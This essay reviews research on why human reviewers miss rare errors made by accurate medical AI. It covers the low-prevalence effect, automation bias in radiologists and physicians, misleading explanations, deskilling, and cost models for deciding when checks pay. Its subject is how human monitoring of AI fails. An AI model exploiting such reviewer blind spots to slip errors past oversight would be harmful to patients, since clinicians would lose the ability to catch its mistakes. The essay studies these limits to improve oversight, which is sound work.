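Radiologists should have an advantage over people watching gauges, because a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with traditional experiments on sustained attention, in which signals soon disappear. Even so, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

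In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used simulated baggage X-rays to show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They could look at each bag for as long as they liked.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this also happens to specialists doing their real jobs. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer.

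| Where the radiologists read the cases | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Normal cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six readers in the laboratory found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a specialist. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the readers thought the patients were real.

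Airport screeners show the effect too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

Only one of these studies, Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, comes close to one target in a thousand. It analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the searchers were playing a game with 78 kinds of forbidden object. They found 92% of the objects that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players weren't professionals, and some of the rare objects may have been harder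 to recognise. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who often catches one kind of AI error may miss a kind that almost never occurs.

### A higher threshold for speaking up

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong readings from correct ones and the amount of evidence the reviewer needs before objecting. When errors are rare, reviewers can miss more of them because they need more evidence to object, even if their ability to tell wrong readings from correct ones hasn't declined.

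Suppose each AI reading gives a radiologist some degree of suspicion, which we can express as a number. For correct readings, the numbers form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For wrong readings, they form the same curve around 3. The radiologist objects whenever the number is above some threshold. If *p* is the share of readings that are wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest errors overall is

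1.5 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ 3

The threshold is the level of suspicion at which a reading is as likely to be wrong as correct. It is higher when wrong readings are rare.

| Share of readings that are wrong | Best threshold | Wrong readings missed | Correct readings overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 79% | 0.007% |

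The radiologist is equally perceptive in every row. In the last row, they catch only 2 of the AI's 10 monthly errors but overturn fewer than one of its 9,990 correct readings, so patients are better off than with the AI alone. With the first row's threshold, the radiologist would catch 9 of the errors but overturn about 670 correct readings.

The best threshold is lower when a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary objection. If it does a hundred times as much, the radiologist should set the threshold at about 2.3. They would then miss 23% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrule about 117 correct readings a month. A high miss rate can therefore be sensible when the two mistakes do equal harm, but unacceptable in a hospital. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that caution about reporting rare things may be a good habit in everyday life but a bad one in cancer screening.

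A higher threshold should reduce false alarms as well as increase misses, and experiments usually show both. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes both changes as typical, along with a tendency to stop searching sooner. In some earlier laboratory research, radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases just as well when disease was rare.

But a higher threshold may not fully explain the mammogram results. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, if the radiologists had only become more reluctant to report, an increase in misses from 12% to 30% should have come with a drop in false alarms from 27% to about 10%. False alarms fell only to 20%, and that drop could have been due to chance. With 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, the figures are too imprecise to show whether the change in threshold was the only cause.

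### Looking less, or thinking about something else

People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image. In some experiments, people get used to pressing the "nothing there" key. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that they may then press it before they have finished looking.

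Attention may matter even more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. For some participants, a T appeared in half the displays, and for others in only a tenth. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

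This was a single online experiment that relied on people's own reports, and the researchers couldn't control whose mind wandered or when. If people found a search difficult, their minds might also have been more likely to wander during it. If the result holds up, it would help explain why misses can rise more than a change of threshold predicts. A distracted radiologist misses a bleed because they haven't properly examined the scan, whatever threshold they would have applied.

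The cause affects what a hospital can do. A rule such as "report anything you would want a colleague to look at" might help if a radiologist notices a suspicious patch but decides not to mention it, but not if the radiologist's mind has wandered and they never notice the patch. Trying harder probably won't help much either. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe says people have little voluntary control over the effect, even when they know how important the search is.

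### Can it be rational to look less?

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling people complacent just because they miss failures. They argued that even a perfect monitor would look only rarely at a reliable machine and so miss some of its failures. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they say that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

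In the gauge experiment, a missed failure is weak evidence that someone checked too rarely. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and noticed any failure present would catch about a third of them, roughly what people with constant automation achieved. To match the other group's 82%, a person would have to look about every 12 seconds. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much harm a missed failure does and how much each glance worsens the steering, and the detection rate doesn't measure either.

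The same reasoning applies to scans. Suppose a careful independent reading takes five minutes and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong on one scan in a thousand, the radiologist must read 2,000 scans on average to catch one error, which takes about 167 hours. If the AI is wrong on 5% of some unusual type of scan, catching one error takes 40 of those scans, or a little over three hours. A radiologist with other patients waiting should therefore spend more time on the unusual scans, even though this means missing some errors in the ordinary ones.

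Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015, in which track workers walked back along a line while trains were running. They had done the same thing earlier that day without trouble, and they all agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. They could learn very little about the danger from the earlier walk, because even a dangerous walk usually ends safely. But calling them complacent doesn't show what a sensible person with their information would have done, which investigators who start from an accident can easily overlook. It would be more useful to know what the workers thought the risk was and why they accepted it.

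To show that someone was complacent, an investigator needs to know how often they looked and how often they should have looked, given how much looking interferes with other tasks and how much harm a missed failure would do. The gauge experiment provides some of this information. People with variable automation caught far more failures and did no worse at steering or managing fuel, so the others could apparently have looked more often without doing measurably worse at those tasks. The others also did no better at catching failures when the automation failed three and a half times as often, which is hard to explain if they were adjusting their checks to the risk.

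An experiment that Gawron describes points to the same conclusion. Forty undergraduates filled in a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they were to complacency, then performed much the same simulator tasks. High scorers did worse at both monitoring the gauges and steering, which suggests that they weren't neglecting the gauges to concentrate on steering. Questionnaire scores were also closely related to how often the students reported everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, so the questionnaire may partly measure general absent-mindedness.

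A defender of Moray and Inagaki could reply that a missed malfunction in a simulator hurts nobody. The participants couldn't work out how much a miss mattered, and the experimenters had told them to concentrate on something else. I think this weakens the case for calling them irrational, but it doesn't explain why people given the same instructions watched much better when the automation varied.

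Records of what people looked at give more direct evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports experiments with a simulated life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. To check a diagnosis, the engineering students in the first experiment usually had to click to open two to four readings, so the researchers could see who had checked properly. In earlier studies with similar simulations, between 21% and 75% of participants had accepted a wrong diagnosis, generally without opening everything they needed.

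But some people look at the right information and still make mistakes. Manzey and colleagues found signs that participants sometimes dismissed a reading that contradicted the aid, and sometimes opened one without taking it in. A hospital's software could record how long a radiologist keeps a scan open. Four seconds would be strong evidence that they didn't examine it carefully, but four minutes would be much weaker evidence that they did.

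Checking takes the radiologist's time, while a missed bleed mainly harms the patient. A radiologist could therefore check exactly as often as their own workload and incentives make worthwhile, and still check too little to protect patients. In that case, the hospital should change the workload or the incentives, because the radiologist is already responding sensibly to both.

### What improves detection

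Reducing workload is the remedy that the cockpit experiments support most clearly, since people with nothing else to do caught nearly all the failures. A hospital could set aside time for reviewing the AI's readings without phone calls or dictation. But this would solve only part of the problem. Wolfe's participants had no other task and still missed 30% of the rarest targets, and a radiologist's mind can wander even without interruptions.

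Variable reliability also helped, but no hospital would deliberately make its AI worse on some days to keep radiologists alert. The hospital could vary what reviewers see in other ways, such as planting known errors. The experiment suggests that constant reliability, which buyers want, makes an AI harder to supervise.

Training seems to work better when it includes failures. Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail affected people more strongly than a long period in which it worked well. In the earlier studies, participants who had never seen the aid fail during training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. So before reviewing an AI's work, a radiologist should see real examples of its mistakes, not just its accuracy figures. But seeing one failure may not be enough. In Riley's first experiments, which Gawron also describes, students used an automated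 aid just as much after it had failed.

Training people to find rare targets has proved difficult. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were correct. This also increased false alarms, which could cancel the benefit when the AI is very accurate.

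### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments involved errors or targets much more common than one in a thousand. In the best-known cockpit experiment, the automation missed at least one malfunction in eight. Targets appeared in between 1% and 10% of images in most of the search experiments, and in about 1% in the mammogram study. Rarer errors are hard to study because so many readings are needed to measure a detection rate. If one reading in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 50 wrong readings requires reviewing 50,000, which would take one radiologist about two years at 100 per working day.

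The error rate also depends on whether the AI answered "yes" or "no." In the earlier example, where 500 of the month's 10,000 scans show a bleed, about 9.5 of the AI's 509 "yes" answers are wrong, or one in 54. Of its 9,491 "no" answers, about one in 19,000 is wrong, which amounts to one missed bleed every two months.

A radiologist checking the "yes" answers is therefore in much the same position as the people in the search experiments, who missed roughly 15% to 30% of targets when targets appeared about as often. Nobody has measured how well specialists do when the rate is one in 19,000. The threshold model and the game results both suggest that they would miss more, but neither gives a figure that a hospital could use. It would therefore be unsafe to assume from a *d* of 0.5 on the "yes" answers that radiologists also catch half of the missed bleeds.

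The radiologist can encounter bleeds more often by reading each scan before seeing the AI's answer. Bleeds would then appear in one in 20 of the scans they search, instead of one in 19,000 of the scans the AI has already marked "no". This takes as long as reading the scans without AI, so a hospital that bought the tool to save time could do this for only some scans.

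## Recognising a wrong answer, and keeping the skill to do so

A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer has their own opinion to compare with it. This protects the patient from a wrong answer only if the radiologist's opinion is right and they keep to it. To find out how often clinicians keep to a correct opinion, researchers have given them wrong AI advice, usually far more often than any hospital would tolerate.

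### An AI that gets steadily worse

In their heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues simulated an AI breakdown. An AI advised 48 participants as they classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced physicians. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten, so half of its advice was wrong overall. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each heart sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone badly wrong.

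Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so they caught 58% of its errors there. They would have done better without the AI. Half of them had to record an answer before seeing the advice, and those first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline, although they all had strong evidence of one. Someone who is right on 80% of recordings, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI about twice in ten recordings. In the last block they would disagree eight times.

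Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own answers had dropped by the third block, although their accuracy hadn't. Trust in the AI didn't clearly fall until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure may have led people to question their own judgement.

Hospitals have overlooked poor performance too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a commercial sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, which gave them little chance to judge its overall accuracy.

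### How much experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 (30%) were wrong.

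| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how many they would have rated correctly without a suggestion, so they may have made some of those errors anyway.

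Two other studies found that more experienced readers were better at resisting wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, and the AI apparently marked a false one on half of them. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) compared radiology residents before and after dedicated training in breast imaging. Misleading advice nearly halved the beginners' accuracy on malignant cases but made no clear difference to the advanced residents. Even when the AI's advice was correct, the beginners gave only 44% of malignant cases the right BI-RADS rating.

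These studies mostly concern things the AI reported wrongly, but a bleed it never mentions may be a greater danger for a hospital. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large. If the same drop occurred with brain scans, a radiologist using an AI that had missed a bleed would be little more than half as likely to find it as one reading the scan without AI.

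Some of this deference has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

### Training doctors to expect mistakes

Clinicians may follow wrong advice because nobody has taught them how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

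Physicians offered error-free AI suggestions scored 85% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed suggestions scored 73%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so some in the flawed group may never have seen the errors.

The trial shows that the course didn't make physicians immune, but not that it was useless. Every participant had taken it, as Sánchez points out, so the trial couldn't test whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

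### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who can't judge an AI's answer directly might still learn from what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

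The AI's labels were worthless in both experiments, because sensitivity didn't differ between the groups. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for everyone | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
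| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the AI's labels look right. They treated more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive", so on average about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with 14 of the other 30. Someone who counted recoveries without allowing for who got the drug would think the AI had sorted the patients well.

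The physicians had some reason to believe the labels. On average, each treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With numbers that small, chance could make the two recovery rates differ by up to 28 percentage points, so the outcomes didn't rule out the difference the physicians believed in. Nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar disease.

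The physicians' overestimate in the second experiment is harder to excuse. Sixty patients were enough to show that the drug's effect was unlikely to exceed about 23 percentage points, yet the physicians rated it at 68 and 47 out of 100. They could have discovered their mistake by withholding the drug more often, especially from patients for whom the AI had recommended it.

A hospital that learns from outcomes has the same problem, because it mostly follows up the AI's "yes" answers. These physicians also had immediate, unambiguous feedback on every patient, which few radiologists get.

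### From frequent errors to rare ones

All these experiments used far more wrong advice than the scan reader's one in a thousand, which in one respect makes their results too optimistic. Someone who sees an AI fail in three cases out of ten has far more chances to grow suspicious than a radiologist who sees one wrong reading every two weeks. If people miss many errors when errors are common, there is little reason to expect them to catch a larger share when errors are rare.

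In another respect, the experiments make deference look worse than it is. A reader in the mammography study who took the first ten suggestions as correct and had no other information would have given the eleventh about a 92% chance of being right. Following it was reasonable, but the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. With an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, the same deference would usually serve patients well.

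The average harm also shrinks with the error rate. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half of the suggestions in the flawed group contained errors, so if those errors caused all the damage, each one lowered the score for its case by about 28 points. If one suggestion in a thousand were wrong, the same loss per error would lower the average score by about 0.03 points. No trial of ordinary size could detect that, although the affected patients would be harmed just as badly.

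The closest evidence on rarer errors comes from a lung pathology trial. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI's output was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and the researchers had planted none of these errors.

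With the AI, the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those 120 readings, a detection rate of 22%. In 93, their diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. Only 12 of these matches seem to reflect automation bias, with the AI leading a pathologist from a right answer to a wrong one. In the other 81, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Working alone, the pathologists were right in at most 39 of the 120 readings, or about a third, compared with 83% of all cases.

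So these were mostly errors that the pathologists couldn't recognise, with or without an AI's influence. The evidence is thin, because each case was read eight times and the 120 wrong outputs therefore came from only about 15 cases. The task also had only two possible answers, so anyone who got a case wrong would match a wrong AI even without being influenced by it. But the result fits the worry that people and AI find the same cases hard. Clinicians may be much better at recognising errors that a researcher invents than the ones a good model still makes.

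The AI raised the pathologists' overall accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%, but the AI alone was right in 97.7% of readings. For each reading where the pathologists were right and the AI was wrong, there were about 13 where the reverse was true.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing means making reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. People who have committed to an answer are supposed to treat the AI's as new evidence instead of starting from it. This didn't help in the heart-sound experiment. When the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered first ended up right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice before answering. With 24 people in each group, that gap alone could be due to chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think forcing does harm. But it does show that people may form a correct opinion, write it down and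 then abandon it.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Designs that made people answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced overreliance compared with showing them the AI's answer and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The participants weren't experts and their choices had no consequences, so the results are better evidence of how people process advice than of what specialists would do.

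In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also had physicians answer first. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But nobody saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from the results whether committing to an answer first made any difference.

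When an AI is rarely wrong, making people more likely to keep their first answers could easily add more errors than it prevents. The radiologist who misreads 3% of scans is wrong in about 300 of 309 monthly disagreements with the 99.9% accurate AI. If forcing led them to keep their own answer in a quarter of those cases, chosen no better than at random, they would correct two or three of the AI's errors and add about 75 of their own.

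Recorded first answers may be more useful to the hospital than to the radiologist. A hospital can count disagreements without knowing who was right. This radiologist and this AI would disagree on about three in every 100 scans. If a fault made the AI wrong on 10% of scans, they would disagree on about 12, which the hospital would notice within days. If the AI's error rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, there would be only one more disagreement per 1,000 scans, which the hospital would probably miss. The heart-sound participants had this evidence on their own screens, but nobody counted the disagreements.

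### Explanations that persuade

An explanation could help a reviewer see that an answer is wrong, provided the reason looks wrong too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians diagnosed the causes of patients' breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays, with an AI's predictions for six cases. Three predictions came from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 didn't.

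Compared with no AI, the ordinary model and its explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations didn't prevent the drop. Some of the explanations should have revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia, but a busy clinician may notice that the AI has highlighted something without asking whether it matters.

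Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but that much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased, and showing the model's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it. Sánchez also cautions that many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the model has answered, and that two such methods can explain the same answer in contradictory ways.

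Sources are a more promising kind of explanation, because a reader can open them. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. The AI was right 93% of the time on questions where they found support, compared with 66% where they found none. Checking the sources therefore helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and physicians used what they found. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it, and 34% if none did.

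The same habit hurt them when the AI was wrong. Physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have been more inclined to see support. Still, this is the pattern one would expect from people using a good but imperfect test.

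The AI was wrong on about 24 of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, and roughly 11 of those wrong answers had a source that most of the raters thought supported them. A hospital that rejected every unsupported answer would remove the other 13 errors, but it would also reject about 25 correct answers. As developers remove the obvious mistakes from a system, a growing share of those that remain may look well supported.

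Showing an AI's confidence has a similar limit. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that it helped people adjust their trust from case to case but did not by itself improve their decisions. A low confidence score helps a person decide better only if they have relevant knowledge that the AI lacks.

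Confidence scores can still be useful to a hospital, even though Vaccaro and colleagues' review found no average benefit. If an AI gave low confidence on 200 scans that contained 7 of its 10 monthly errors, a radiologist could use the score to decide which scans to spend more time on or get help with. The other three errors would be among 9,800 scans marked as nearly certain, where the display would make a radiologist less likely to object. A score is worth showing only if the hospital has checked that low-confidence readings are wrong more often.

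### What happened to colonoscopists

Most of these aids rely on the reviewer being able to do the job alone. Reviewers could slowly lose that ability because the AI now does the work, a process called deskilling, and the AI's good record would hide the loss.

The best-known evidence comes from four centres in Poland that introduced AI to detect polyps during colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared the centres' adenoma detection rates in the three months before they introduced AI and the three months after, counting only procedures performed without it. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed the procedures.

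They found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true change could be slight or very serious. Exposure to AI remained associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Sánchez notes that changes in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall, and that three months is too short to show whether any loss is lasting. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They might have searched less carefully because they had got used to being prompted by a machine, and a habit could be easier to reverse than a lost skill. Sánchez classes the finding as an early signal, and it was the only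 direct evidence on deskilling that the review's search found.

AI could still be worth using despite a loss of this size. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital gained 14.4 percentage points whenever its doctors used AI and lost 6 whenever they didn't, detection would improve overall as long as they used it in at least 30% of procedures. The two figures come from different patients, so this is only an illustration of why a hospital could accept some deskilling in return for better care.

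The calculation is different for overseers, because they need unaided skill to catch the AI's errors. Suppose deskilling lowered a radiologist's detection rate for those errors from 50% to 40%. In an ordinary month, with 10 wrong readings, the radiologist would miss 6 instead of 5. In a month when a fault caused 1,000 wrong readings, they would miss 600 instead of 500. The loss of skill has almost no effect until such a fault occurs, so nobody has much reason to notice it earlier.

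### What pilots forget

Airlines have worried for decades that automation erodes pilots' skills, but those skills don't all fade at the same rate. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

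Pilots who let their minds wander more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The researchers concluded that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots follow what the automation is doing. The study had 16 pilots and didn't randomly assign them to different habits, so it can't rule out that less able pilots let their minds wander more.

Haslbeck and Hoermann tested hand-flying more strictly in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings each month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. These results are less reassuring than those of the 747 study, perhaps because precise measurements of the flight path detect a decline that an examiner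 would let pass.

Reading scans has more in common with the mental tasks than with holding an aircraft on course. If the comparison holds, radiologists might still find their way around an image quickly but get worse at deciding, without a prompt, that something in it is wrong. Nobody has tested this in radiologists who work with a very accurate AI.

### What practice has been shown to preserve

Many people recommend regular unaided work. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, reports calls in the ultrasound literature for training that preserves unaided competence while teaching people about AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that recording an answer first may help preserve diagnostic skill, even though it didn't improve decisions in their experiment. Both proposals are plausible, but neither source tests them over time. The evidence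 doesn't establish how many unaided scans a month would keep a radiologist competent, or whether one long session works better than several short ones.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that frequent practice helps, but they compared pilots with different jobs and didn't assign anyone a practice schedule. In the Polish study, the 19 endoscopists averaged about 14 unaided procedures a month each before the AI arrived and 11 a month afterwards. If AI did cause the fall in detection, 11 unaided procedures a month weren't enough to prevent it.

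The content of the sessions may therefore matter as much as their number. A radiologist who reads 100 ordinary scans without AI will see about five bleeds, and may not hear for weeks whether they missed one. Archived cases with known outcomes could include many more bleeds and some of the AI's past errors, and the radiologist could learn the answer straight away. In the visual search experiments, short bursts of this kind of practice improved detection but also increased false alarms.

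Such sessions would also let a hospital test for deskilling, though the test would need many scans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of bleeds found, the hospital would need about 200 bleeds before the change and 200 after. Each period would therefore require roughly 4,000 ordinary scans, or 400 archived scans if half of them show a bleed. One radiologist could read 400 scans in four working days. A department of ten could read 40 each, but this would measure only the department's average, which might hide a large decline in one radiologist's skill.

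## Choosing what to check and measuring what reviewers catch

Radiologists don't have time to carefully check 10,000 readings a month, so a hospital has to choose which ones to check. The choice depends on how long a check takes, how much harm it is likely to prevent, and the detection rate *d*, which the hospital can measure by planting known errors among the AI's real readings.

### When a check pays

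Let *L* be the loss averted by catching an error, *c* the cost of one check and *M* the cost of a false override, all in dollars. A check corrects an error with probability p × d and spoils a correct reading with probability (1 − p) × f. On average, it is worth doing if

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

If checks were free and both kinds of mistake cost the same, this would be the override condition again.

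Suppose a check costs $5, or a little under two minutes of a radiologist's time at $170 an hour. The AI is wrong on 0.1% of readings, and the radiologist catches 30% of its errors and never overrules a correct reading. Checking all 10,000 readings in a month then costs $50,000 and catches 3 errors. This pays only if catching an error averts a loss of more than about $16,700.

An *f* of zero is optimistic because people often overrule accurate systems when they shouldn't, as In-Mind explains. If the radiologist wrongly changes 0.2% of correct readings, and each change leads to an unnecessary $200 scan, the break-even loss rises to about $18,000. If each change instead leads to $5,000 of unnecessary treatment, the break-even loss rises to about $50,000, because false overrides then cost twice as much as the radiologist's time.

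A longer check costs more but also catches more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which a reviewer has found an existing error after *V* minutes with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 30% of errors in just under two minutes, 63% in five and 86% in ten. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the last, so at some point it is better to stop.

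Checking isn't worth starting if the AI is accurate enough. In Lijo's example, an error takes 600 minutes to fix if the reviewer misses it and 10 if the reviewer catches it, so catching it saves 590 minutes. A 5-minute check is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time (5 ÷ 590). If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, catching an error would have to save about 83 hours of work to justify the same check.

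Lijo also shows that a better AI may not lead to better finished work. As long as the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, a reviewer who spends the ideal amount of time checking will let errors through at a rate of 0.85%. When the AI improves, the reviewer saves time by checking less, which exactly cancels the gain in accuracy. Finished work improves only once the AI is good enough that the reviewer stops checking.

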